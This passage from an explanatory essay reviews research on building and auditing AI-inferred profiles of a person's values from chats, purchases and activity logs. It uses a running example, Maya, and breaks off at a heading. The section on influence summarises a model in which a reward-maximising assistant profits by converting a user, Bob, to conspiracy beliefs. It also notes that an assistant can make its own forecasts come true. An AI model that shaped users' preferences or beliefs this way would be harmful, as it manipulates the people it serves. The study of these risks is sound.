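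The system splits the log into conversations wherever two hours pass without a message. It replaces names with labels and passes each conversation to Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google, which the researchers ran on university-managed infrastructure. The model rates each of the ten Schwartz values from 1, if the person acts against it, to 5, if she strongly demonstrates it. When a conversation contains no evidence about a value, the model has to answer "no data", and the system leaves that rating out. In early tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up.

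The model also gives two scores from 0 to 100. Insight is its estimate of how useful the whole conversation is for learning about the person's values, and confidence is its estimate of how much evidence there is for one rating. Together they determine the weight of conversation *i* for value *k*:

$$w_{ik} = \left[(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\frac{\text{insight}_i}{100}\right]\times\frac{\text{confidence}_{ik}}{100}$$

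The profile's score for the value is then a weighted average of the ratings *s*:

$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{\sum_i w_{ik}\,s_{ik}}{\sum_i w_{ik}}$$

The number α controls how much insight matters. Koo and colleagues set it at 0.8, so that a conversation with an insight score of 100 counts five times as much as one with a score of 0, if confidence is the same. Suppose Maya has two conversations with her brother. In a long one about their father's health, the model rates her benevolence at 5, with insight 100 and confidence 90. In a short one about a parking space, it rates her benevolence at 2, with insight 0 and confidence 50. The weights are:

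$$(0.2+0.8\times 1)\times 0.9 = 0.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.2+0.8\times 0)\times 0.5 = 0.1$$

Her benevolence score is therefore (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 4.7. A plain average would be 3.5.

The weighting prevents small talk from swamping the conversations that matter, but it also makes the profile depend on which conversations the model scores highly. If the model gives high insight scores to talk about feelings and low ones to a curt refusal to lend money, Maya will seem kinder than she is. The researchers chose 0.8 because people in a pilot study found that it produced profiles closer to their own view of each relationship, so self-perception had already influenced the design that the main study then tested against self-perception.

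### How accurate Value Faces is

The researchers first tested whether the profiles differ between relationships. They built a profile of each relationship from 70 per cent of its conversations and drew test conversations from the rest. They then assigned each test conversation to the relationship with the most similar profile. The assignments were correct 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance.

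Values may not be the only reason for this result. One participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible), and he attributed the score to the chat's topic. A conversation about speedrunning might get a high achievement rating whoever takes part. The test shows that the ratings contain information about the relationship, but some of that information may be about the topic.

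In the second test, participants rated statements of the form "I show more achievement toward this person than toward that one" before they saw any results. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. This figure covers only the largest differences that the system found for each participant. The researchers reasoned that people cannot judge very small differences in their own behaviour, so a mismatch there would not show whether the system or the person was wrong.

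The ratings also reproduced Schwartz's circle, with an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values and −0.17 between opposite values. This is weaker support than it seems, because the language model was instructed to act as an assistant specialising in Schwartz's theory. A model that has learned the theory could produce the circle from that knowledge, whatever the people in the chats valued.

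When participants opened the conversations behind their scores, they found the sort of mistakes a stranger would make. One man had a low universalism rating because the model had taken a joke to his mother literally. The model interpreted another man's effort to finish a task as concern for his group, but he said he "just wanted to get things done". Missing evidence is harder to notice. One participant texts his friends but phones his father about anything important, so his messages to his father leave those subjects out. The same would be true of Maya if she saved serious subjects for Sundays.

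### One person, several profiles

Value Faces measures the values a person expresses in each relationship, which Koo and colleagues call demonstrated values, rather than producing a single profile of the person. They regard none of the resulting profiles as more authentic than the others. One participant had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another. In his chats for the project he led, he expressed the value of power more and benevolence less, which he attributed to his role.

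Combining such profiles can be misleading. Suppose Maya scores 4.6 for self-direction with her colleagues and 1.8 with her father, to whom she usually defers. The average, 3.2, doesn't describe her with either. If the system instead gives every conversation equal weight, and nine out of ten are with colleagues, her score rises to 4.3 only because she has more conversations at work.

An assistant that drafts Maya's messages would therefore do better with a separate profile for each relationship. It could be direct with her colleagues and more deferential with her father. But some decisions, such as whether to spend her savings on a course, don't belong to any one relationship. Nothing in the profiles shows which one should count in those decisions, so someone has to choose.

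Maya's values may not change with her company. She may have one stable value, such as respect for her father's experience, that leads her to defer only to him. This is consistent with Schwartz's theory, in which a value influences action only when the situation makes it relevant. One participant thought that the values that stayed the same across her relationships described herself, while those that varied described how she treated different people. This rule would miss a value that few of her conversations touch on. Another participant said that he cared about achievement far more than his chats showed.

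### A month of conversation with a chatbot

Some researchers want to infer a person's general values from conversation. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people in their twenties to chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to behave like a curious friend, with no mention of values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in the questionnaire with 57 portraits, and a language model answered the same questions on their behalf, using only the chats.

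Across the nineteen values, the model's scores correlated at about 0.58 with people's own. On average, the model gave exactly the same answer as the person 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Random answers would match exactly about 17 per cent of the time and come within one point between a third and a half of the time, depending on the person's answer.

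The averages hide large differences between values. For freedom of thought, the model came within one point 74.6 per cent of the time, but its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.01, so it was hardly better than chance at telling participants apart. Presumably most of them rated freedom of thought highly, in which case a model can come close by giving everyone a high rating. The model did much better on humility (kappa 0.48) and achievement (0.41).

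Participants also compared two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and the other on the model's, without knowing which was which. Of these participants, 75 per cent preferred the chart based on their own answers. Some who preferred the model's chart blamed their own answers. One had misread several questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she might give stronger answers next time.

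Participants could read the model's reasons for each answer, which made some of its mistakes easy to trace:

| What the portrait describes | Person's answer | Model's answer | What the model relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting a secure and stable country | 5 | 2 | The subject had not come up |
| Wanting to be wealthy | 5 | 2 | He had eaten a good, cheap kebab |
| Wanting never to be shamed | 3 | 6 | She had said she felt embarrassed to exist |
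| Wanting power over people | 2 | 5 | He had enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot |

In the first case, the model inferred that the person didn't care about something because they hadn't mentioned it. Value Faces has a "no data" rating to prevent this mistake, but a model that fills in a whole questionnaire has to give every item a number. In the second case, the model drew a faulty inference from the kebab, since someone who wants to be rich has good reason to buy cheap lunches. An assistant could make the same mistake with Maya's eggs. In the third case, the model confused a private feeling with concern about reputation. The woman said she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

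The model sometimes reached the right answer from thin evidence. One participant had never discussed national security with Day, but he had talked about strategy games, the risks of AI and his plans for law school. The model inferred from these topics that he cared about his country's stability and gave a 5, which matched his own answer.

The model's explanations also changed what people believed about themselves. The man who had given 5 for a secure country read that he didn't think about the subject, and replied, "Wait, this one is really true." He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded him to disown a value he holds; his new answer is consistent with either. A woman who had rated her care for nature at 5 accepted the model's 2 as fair because she did little to protect the environment, though the question was about how much she cared.

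### Predicting answers to new questions

A system that has understood someone's values should be able to predict how she will answer a question it has not seen her answer. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, created a test of this called IndieValueCatalog. It uses the answers of 93,279 people to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The researchers turned the answers into statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death", and gave a model up to 200 statements from one person. The model then had to choose which of several new statements the same person would make. On the easier of two versions, which groups similar answers together, the results were:

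| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o, with no information about the person | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o, with demographic information only | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5 |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 65.0 |
| Choosing the most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7 |
| A small language model trained on other people's answers | 74.7 |

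These scores are out of date because current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, but the comparison between methods is still useful. Given 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the person. A simple search for people with similar answers came within about one point of the best trained model, although it doesn't model anyone's reasons. A system can therefore predict much of what people say they value without modelling why they value it.

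If most people rank benevolence high and power low, a model can produce a fairly accurate profile of Maya without learning anything about her in particular. This may explain part of the correlation of 0.58 in *AI and My Values*. To separate general knowledge from personal knowledge, researchers can compare each profile with that of a typical person of the same age and country.

*ExpertIVS* (2026) reports a much higher score for a newer system on the same survey, the World Values Survey. Simulated individuals filled in the survey again and matched the value orientations of the real people they represented 90.78 per cent of the time. This score is not comparable with those for predicting unseen answers, because the test measured whether a simulation could recover answers the person had already given.

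### Ten quick choices

In practice, people often don't finish questionnaires. *Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier versions of the researchers' system, one using long surveys that few people completed and another using a chat that about a fifth of users left after a few exchanges. The researchers then switched to about ten either-or choices, such as whether to keep communication casual or maintain a professional distance. Each choice took less than ten seconds.

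The choices can adjust how a language model writes. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers collect these numbers for examples that a user likes and examples that she dislikes, average each set, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{liked}} - \bar{h}_{\text{disliked}}$$

Adding *v* to the model's internal numbers while it writes makes the new text more like the kind the user liked. In a pilot study with 20 people and two older models, about 70 to 85 per cent of participants thought this brought the style or tone closer to the preference they had stated.

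The pilot provides evidence about tone but little about values. A person who prefers blunt answers may value honesty, or she may be in a hurry. Forced choices also don't let people answer "neither" or "it depends". Maya could not rank either law or teaching above the other, so a forced choice would have recorded a preference she did not have.

### Personas from activity logs

Other systems don't ask the user any questions. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses real search and click records from a large Korean-language online service, as well as two public collections. A language model summarises each day's activity as short notes about what the user was trying to do. A second model groups the notes and gives each group a description, called a persona, with a list of the notes that support it. On the Korean service, the models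 reduced an average of 291 log entries per person over two weeks to about 84 notes and then 4.8 personas.

The researchers trained the second model to write personas that the evidence supports, using another language model as the judge. In one example, the model described a user as a "practical homemaker and household manager" before training and as a "household shopper with frequent Costco use" afterwards. The second description is easier to defend because it claims less, and it is closer to the detective's record than to the shopping list. This kind of training would probably change a description of Maya from "thrifty" to "buys the cheapest eggs", which is accurate but adds nothing to the log.

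GPT-5.1, as an outside judge, gave the trained model's personas 0.893 out of 1 for truthfulness, compared with 0.725 for personas it had written itself. The trained model's personas were also better at predicting what people would click on the following week. These tests compare personas with the log and with later behaviour, but they don't measure whether users would recognise themselves in the personas or whether they value what they click on.

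The test in *LogToPersona*, by Samsung researchers (Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026), has a correct answer for every user, but only because the users are fictional. A language model invented 1,600 people and then wrote a day of phone activity to match each one. Nine models small enough to consider for use on phones inferred details such as jobs, routines, spending habits and motivations from these logs, with average scores between 69.3 and 77.3 out of 100. Because the logs were written to fit the people, the scores measure how well one model can recover what another put in. A real day contains many more things that reveal nothing about a person, such as a delayed train or a colleague's birthday.

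Alajrami and colleagues also found that removing near-duplicate entries cut the average log by 61 per cent with little effect on the scores. This makes sense for facts such as a person's job, which one clear entry can establish. But over longer periods it could discard evidence about values, because visiting a father six Sundays in a row suggests something that a single visit does not.

### What self-report can validate

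Most of these studies check a profile's accuracy by comparing it with what people say about themselves. But people misread questions, give the answers they would like to be true, and react to the wording. One participant in *AI and My Values* found it hard to say whether she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because she worried that saying yes would make her sound like a Republican.

Researchers can measure one part of this problem by checking whether a person's answers to the three portraits for a value agree. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is close to 1 when such answers rise and fall together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For the participants in *AI and My Values*, the median alpha was 0.72, but for freedom of thought it was only 0.18. The median for the model's answers was 0.78. Two unreliable measures cannot be expected to agree perfectly even when they measure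 the same thing, and the highest correlation we should expect between them is roughly:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{0.72 \times 0.78} \approx 0.75$$

The correlation of 0.58 is therefore better than it looks, because the realistic maximum was nearer 0.75 than 1. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that errors in the questionnaire are unrelated to errors in the model's answers, which may be false. For example, a person who likes to seem modest can do so in both a questionnaire and a chat, and both sources will then give the same false picture.

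People also tend to accept descriptions that have nothing to do with them. Yun and colleagues asked participants to rate how much several AI-written answers sounded like them, from 1 to 6. For questions the participants wrote themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers based on random values still averaged 3.70. A rating of "a little like me" is therefore weak evidence that a profile is accurate. Answers based on the nineteen scores from the questionnaire averaged 4.62, so half an hour or less of direct questions did nearly as well as a month of conversation.

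Participants in the Value Faces study described their relationships before they saw any results, so the system could not have influenced their answers. Once someone has read a persuasive explanation of her values, her agreement with it is no longer independent evidence that it is true.

How much weight to give a person's self-report depends on the claim. Maya's receipts can outweigh her denial that she spends more when she is tired. But if a profile lists her evenings of short videos as something she values, and she denies it after reflection, her denial counts for more than the minutes she watched, because valuing something includes endorsing it.

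When a person disputes their profile, a designer can look for a situation in which the profile and the person's own account predict different choices. Suppose Maya always buys the cheapest eggs, so her profile describes her as indifferent to how hens live, but she says she does care. Her usual purchases can't settle this, because she might choose the cheapest eggs for their price whether or not she cares. A better test would be a week in which free-range eggs cost the same as the others. If she chose the free-range eggs every time that week, she would probably be right about herself, though she might just think they taste better. The assistant would have to ask her to find out.

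## Values that change while they are being recorded

In the seventh week of her log, Maya buys free-range eggs for the first time, at the usual higher price. There are at least four possible explanations. She may have picked up the wrong box, which is noise. She may always have cared about animals but only just learned how caged hens live, which is new information. She may have started to care about animals, which is a change of values. Or her assistant may have started showing her an "ethical shopping" score that she wanted to raise, which is influence by the recording system.

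A designer should treat these cases differently, even though the log entry would be the same in each. A slip should hardly affect the profile. New information doesn't change Maya's values, but it changes what she will want to buy, perhaps including milk. A change of values makes the earlier entries out of date. If she was responding to the score, the purchase may reflect the score's influence more than her values. The causes can also overlap, since a film about hens might both inform her and change her values.

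### Choosing between kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's moral choices vary over several days. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions.

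For each repeated case, the researchers found each person's most common answer and counted how often that person gave a different one. The average was between 6 and 20 per cent, depending on the case. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly balanced. In a smaller earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Participants changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

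We should expect some of this even from people whose values never change. Suppose someone has a fixed view but gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability 0.05. Two of her answers differ when exactly one of them is a mistake:

$$2 \times 0.05 \times (1-0.05) = 0.095$$

She therefore contradicts herself 9.5 per cent of the time. By the same formula, someone who departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time will give two different answers 32 per cent of the time.

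The order of the answers can help separate mistakes from change. The sequences AAAAABBB and ABAABAAB both contain three departures from the usual answer, so they get the same stability score, but the first looks like a change of mind and the second like random mistakes. If the order were random, only one arrangement in 56 would put all three Bs at the end. If mistakes are equally likely throughout, answers a week apart should differ no more often than answers an hour apart. If values are changing, answers should differ more often as the gap grows.

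Keswani and colleagues found a trend of this kind. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 new pairs of patients. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. Constant noise would make the models differ, because 60 answers cannot determine eight weights exactly, but it would not make them differ more as the gap between sessions grew. Growing boredom might, if it led people to make more mistakes in later sessions.

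The researchers also divided people by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied more and more on the facts they considered most important. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out what they thought, which would make the later answers better. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many facts and changed the weight they gave them. Some may still have been making up their minds, and others may have faced choices in which neither patient seemed the better one to save.

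Instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. This is weak evidence that values changed, because even a perfect model of someone's values cannot predict her mistakes. In three of the four tests, personal models also got worse for the unstable group as people answered more questions after the training session. This is stronger evidence, though fatigue could again be responsible. The study lasted at most about two weeks and used laypeople's hypothetical choices, so it cannot show how much values change over years.

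### Four ways to combine old and new entries

A designer who doesn't know why two entries conflict still needs a rule for combining them. Suppose Maya's log has one egg purchase a month for a year, with the cheapest eggs in the first ten months and free-range eggs in the last two. One option is to give an entry that is *t* months old the weight

$$w = e^{-kt}$$

where *k* controls how fast entries fade. If *k* is 0.69, an entry loses half its weight every month. The rules then give very different profiles:

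| Rule | Weight of the free-range purchases | Whose view counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 17% | Maya as she was for most of the year |
| Fading weight | 75% | Maya as she has been recently |
| Latest entry | 100% | Maya on her last shopping trip |
| Ask her | Depends on her answer | Maya at the moment she answers |

Equal weight works well if the differences are noise, but it lets ten months of purchases outweigh a real change of mind. Using only the latest entry captures a real change at once, but a single wrong box would also rewrite the profile. Fading weight is a compromise, and somebody has to choose *k*. Data on how quickly people change can help with that choice, but cannot determine whether Maya's present view should override a commitment she made last year.

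In notes on a prototype that interviews people about their values, Case (2024) builds fading into Bayes' rule. The system starts with a language model's guess about how much people in general want something, then updates the guess using what this person says. As a statement gets older, its influence shrinks:

$$P(\text{value} \mid \text{text}) \propto P(\text{value}) \times P(\text{text} \mid \text{value})^{\,e^{-kt}}$$

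Suppose the system starts with a 50 per cent chance that Maya cares about hens, and she then says something that is nine times as likely to come from a person who does as from one who doesn't. The chance rises to 90 per cent. The system gives her remark less weight as time passes. At half weight, the factor of nine shrinks to √9 = 3 and the chance falls to 75 per cent. Eventually it returns to 50 per cent, and the system raises the subject again without any special instruction, because it asks about whatever it is least certain of. Case suggests reducing the weight at different speeds for different values, since taste in fashion changes quickly and sexual orientation hardly ever does.

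This is a sensible way to estimate what Maya wants now, but if she says nothing for long enough, the system treats her as an average person. Case also treats evidence as new whenever someone repeats it, so a log that used this rule would keep her nightly videos at full weight while a resolution she wrote down once in January gradually lost weight.

Of the four rules, only asking can reveal *why* an entry changed, but the answer may depend on when the question is asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant asks her at dinner time what she wants, she will give her later preference. If it keeps to her original instruction, it may be holding her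 to a view she has given up for good reasons. The wording of a question matters too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, although the numbers were equivalent.

### Asking again after the event

One way to learn the reasons for a change is to ask the same person twice and record what happened in between. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension, BITE, that does this for advice from chatbots. When a conversation concerns one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, BITE asks the user to rate the chatbot's answer. If she later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows her the conversation again and asks whether she would change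 her ratings. It also asks whether she will share her browsing history from the time in between, which stays on her computer unless she agrees.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Of the five measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If nothing had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general fall in trust.

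The participants' explanations are more useful than the averages. One woman had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, and one of them pointed out that it had been repealed. She lowered her rating because of this new information, and her values need not have changed. Another participant said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so she became more critical of it. The surveys had helped to change the opinion they were meant to record. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may have this effect.

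BITE measures opinions of a chatbot's answers rather than values, but the method would suit a value profile. A few days after Maya bought the free-range eggs, her assistant could show her the purchase and ask what led to it and whether she would do it again.

### When the record changes the person

An assistant's questions can change what a person thinks, and so can its explanations, as happened when a participant in *AI and My Values* disowned his own answer. A score on permanent display may have a stronger effect. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who went on a long European holiday with a friend and planned their days around the step counts on their Fitbits. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

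Value capture, in Nguyen's sense, has three parts:

1. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or that she is still working out.
2. Her surroundings offer her a simplified version of them, often a number.
3. She adopts this version unchanged, and it comes to dominate her decisions in that part of her life.

A person can use a step counter without undergoing value capture. Someone who wants to feel better may set a daily step target, check after a few months whether she does feel better, and drop the target if she does not. She is still using the number to serve her own idea of health. Value capture can be hard to notice, because a person may keep describing her values in the same words while she starts to judge her success by the number.

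A value profile could have this effect on Maya. Suppose her assistant shows a "family" score that rises with each Sunday visit. She still says she wants to be a good daughter, but she now visits every Sunday to protect the score, even when her father would rather she came with him to a hospital appointment on Wednesday. The log would show perfect attendance, and the profile would show her valuing family more than ever. The designer could check for this by hiding the score for some weeks and seeing whether her visits changed.

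Nobody has to intend such an effect. Carroll and colleagues show how it can arise when engineers train a system to satisfy people whose preferences it can influence. In their model, θₜ stands for a person's state of mind at step *t*, including her preferences and beliefs. The system's action *aₜ* earns a reward that depends on θₜ, and may also change what θ will be at the next step. Many recommender systems in effect maximise the sum of the rewards people give at the time:

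$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here *sₜ* is the state of the world. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each one after that has a reward of 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead gets the most reward by converting him.

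If a rule for deciding whose judgement counts is used only to summarise Maya's log, a bad rule produces an inaccurate profile. When engineers train an assistant to score well by that rule, it also determines which changes in Maya would raise the assistant's score. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a fault in each. If only the person's final judgement counts, the assistant can gain by changing her in any way that makes her easier to please.

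Using only her first judgement is also unsafe, because it can hold her to views she would have outgrown, and can even push her away from those views. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and keep him in that life. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing, which in Bob's case means it can never act.

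These are invented examples with known rewards, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

### Which influence is acceptable

Parents, teachers and friends also change what people value, and few people would want to have grown up without them. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend. Carroll and colleagues note that in teaching and therapy, influence may be the main reason for using a system. An objection to an assistant that has changed Maya therefore has to be about how it changed her or what it changed her into.

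Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on a system's influence. Most cases of bad influence would probably break at least one of them, but each limit taken alone allows some bad influence and rules out some that is good:

| Proposed limit | Bad influence it could allow | Good influence it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The person's motives should not be in lasting conflict | An assistant soothes Alice's worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt | A friend makes her uneasy about a job that harms people |
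| She should approve of the result at the end | Bob, now a believer, is glad that the system converted him | A teacher's strictness, if she still resents it when someone asks |
| The change should be small and slow compared with a baseline | A slight push towards a shop that pays the assistant's maker | A month of therapy that transforms her life |
| Her factual errors should not increase | An accurate step counter takes over her holiday | A first lesson that simplifies a subject |
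| When her preferences are uncertain, her options should stay open | A score that she could switch off but never does | Encouragement to commit herself to one career |

The limit on factual errors is the easiest to defend, because it rules out what happened to Bob without relying on his opinion before or after. It would also cover Alice if the assistant soothed her with false claims about her health. But it applies only to factual beliefs, not to moral disagreements.

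The limit on the size of a change depends on the baseline, and choosing a baseline requires a value judgement about what normal or good development looks like. One option is how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. But if Maya's assistant does nothing, a video app still competes for her evenings, and its makers may have designed it to hold her attention. Kanwal and Tran accept that this baseline is inadequate where someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, and suggest that a human tutor might be a better baseline for a teaching system.

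The couple with the Fitbits might pass all five tests. The count was accurate, they could have taken the devices off, and they may have been pleased with their holiday. Nguyen's objection would still apply if they had consented, since many people buy a step counter because they want it to motivate them. He asks whether people go on adjusting a value to suit their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he first tried to climb harder and harder routes, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He enjoyed it once he began to look for elegant routes and climb them with control. Similarly, his friend would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had still loved jazz in exactly the way she did.

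This test explains the difference between the friend and the Fitbit better than any of the five limits. It is less convincing for values that need no adjustment. Someone who learned from her parents not to cheat and has never changed the rule has not obviously lost anything. Nguyen allows for such cases by treating capture as a trade-off that is sometimes worth making.

A value profile built from one person's own record can seem to pass Nguyen's test when it doesn't, because the system has done the adjusting, often by fitting her into the ten standard Schwartz values. Maya would have more control if she could rewrite the categories, delete the ones that mean nothing to her and turn off the scores. If she replaced "benevolence: 4.7" with "being there when Dad needs me", the assistant would have a reason to suggest the Wednesday appointment.

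## What an audit of a person's recorded values can check

Suppose the maker of Maya's assistant tells her that her value profile is accurate. Nobody can audit that statement as it stands, because "accurate" could mean that her purchases really happened, that the profile predicts what she will buy next, or that she would endorse it. An audit uses evidence to check a definite claim about a record against a stated standard that the claim could fail to meet. It also needs an auditor who can report a failure without losing anything by it. A company that checks its own profiles usually lacks such an auditor.

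### Whether the entries are genuine

An auditor can check the egg purchases in Maya's log against till receipts, and her 26 logged drives against the car's mileage. To make tampering visible, whoever keeps the log can use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from its text and the previous entry's code. If someone changes "cheapest eggs" to "free-range eggs" in week two, the codes from that point on no longer match. The keeper could recompute all of those codes, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest one.

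These checks cannot show that the log is complete, since something Maya buys with cash at a market may leave no trace. They also cannot always show whose choice an entry records. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) covers the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people and the search and video histories of 212 of them. Video histories were generally the poorest guide to a person's traits, partly because members of a household watch on each other's accounts. An entry can also record what a person really typed without describing that person, as with one user's message that began "I am a Bird" but was a riddle.

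### Whether the choices are consistent

Economists have a precise test of whether a set of purchases could come from one fixed ranking. Suppose eggs cost €1 a box and bread costs €2 a loaf one week, and Maya buys one box and two loaves. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two boxes and one loaf.

| Prices | Cost of one box and two loaves | Cost of two boxes and one loaf |
|---|---|---|
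| Eggs €1, bread €2 | €5 (bought) | €4 |
| Eggs €2, bread €1 | €4 | €5 (bought) |

In the first week she paid €5 for one basket when she could have had the other for €4. If more food is always better for her, she must rank the basket she bought higher, because she could have bought the other one and spent the remaining euro on extra food. By the same reasoning, she must rank the other basket higher in the second week, so no fixed ranking fits both weeks.

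The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which the economist Hal Varian formulated in 1982, building on work by Sydney Afriat. Write *x*ₜ for the basket a person buys at prices *p*ₜ. She directly reveals a preference for *x*ₜ over *x*ₛ if she could have afforded *x*ₛ at the time, that is, if *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ. Write *x*ₜ *R* *x*ₛ if a chain of such choices leads from one basket to the other. GARP then requires:

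$$x_t \, R \, x_s \;\Rightarrow\; p_s \cdot x_s \le p_s \cdot x_t$$

If a person's choices rank basket *t* at least as high as basket *s*, then *t* must have cost at least as much as *s* when she bought *s*. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases meets this condition exactly when some utility function that increases with quantity fits all of them.

A plain pass or fail treats a slip worth two cents like one worth half the budget. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the conflicts are. It shrinks every budget by a factor *e* before asking what else the person could have afforded:

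$$e\,(p_t \cdot x_t) \ge p_t \cdot x_s$$

The index is the largest *e* at which no conflict remains. For Maya, any *e* above 0.8 leaves her with more than €4, so she could still have bought the other basket and had money left over. At 0.8 she has exactly €4 and the conflict disappears, so her index is 0.8. Roughly, if she did have a fixed ranking, she wasted up to a fifth of her money.

A high score can mean very little, because some sets of prices make the test easy to pass. Suppose a shopper splits €5 between eggs and bread at random each week. At these prices, her choices conflict only if she spends less than a third of the money on the cheaper food in both weeks. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so she passes eight times out of nine. An auditor should therefore report how often random choices would pass at the same prices.

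### Results from shopping records

In a 2011 paper, Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum applied these ideas to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. They measured conflicts by how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. In Maya's case, the trader would buy each basket in the week when it cost €4 and sell it to her in the week when she was willing to pay €5. The trader would make €2, which is 20 per cent of the €10 she spent. Many of the real households violated the axiom, but a trader could typically have taken only a few per cent of their spending.

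Small conflicts in real shopping are not necessarily mistakes. Maya may have had guests, or filled the freezer when bread was cheap, and a test that treats each week's purchases as that week's consumption will give misleading results. If she changes her mind about which eggs to buy after learning how caged hens live, her purchases before and after may not fit a single ranking, although each made sense at the time.

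Consistency seems to be related to how well people manage money. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues gave more than 1,000 Dutch adults 25 choices between risky investments, and reported in 2014 that people whose efficiency index was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. But consistency is not evidence that someone's values are good. In a 2002 experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, 176 students divided money between themselves and a stranger, at varying costs of giving. About nine in ten satisfied the axiom, including some who kept everything and some who always equalised the payments.

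Consistency also doesn't show that a person endorses her choices. A smoker who buys cigarettes before anything else can pass a consistency test perfectly, even if she wishes every week that she didn't buy them. A program that always spends half the money on each of two goods can pass too. Yiting Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a GPT model from OpenAI made more consistent budget choices than people did. This shows that the model followed a stable pattern, but not that it cared about the goods.

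The test does not apply to most of Maya's log. Her Sundays have no price, and to include them, an economist would have to assume what else she could have done with the time and what it was worth to her.

### Whether the profile predicts new choices

An auditor can freeze Maya's profile, write down its forecasts for next month, and compare them with what she does. The forecasts should also be more accurate than those for a typical person of her age and country, since these can be nearly as accurate as forecasts from a personal profile. Passing this test would show that the profile is useful for planning deliveries, but not what she values, because incompatible accounts of her values can predict the same choices.

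The assistant can also make its own forecasts come true. If it predicts that she will watch 70 minutes of videos and then queues that many, an accurate forecast is weak evidence that it understood her. The auditor could separate prediction from influence by switching off the assistant's suggestions on randomly chosen evenings and scoring only the forecasts for those evenings.

### Whether the person endorses it

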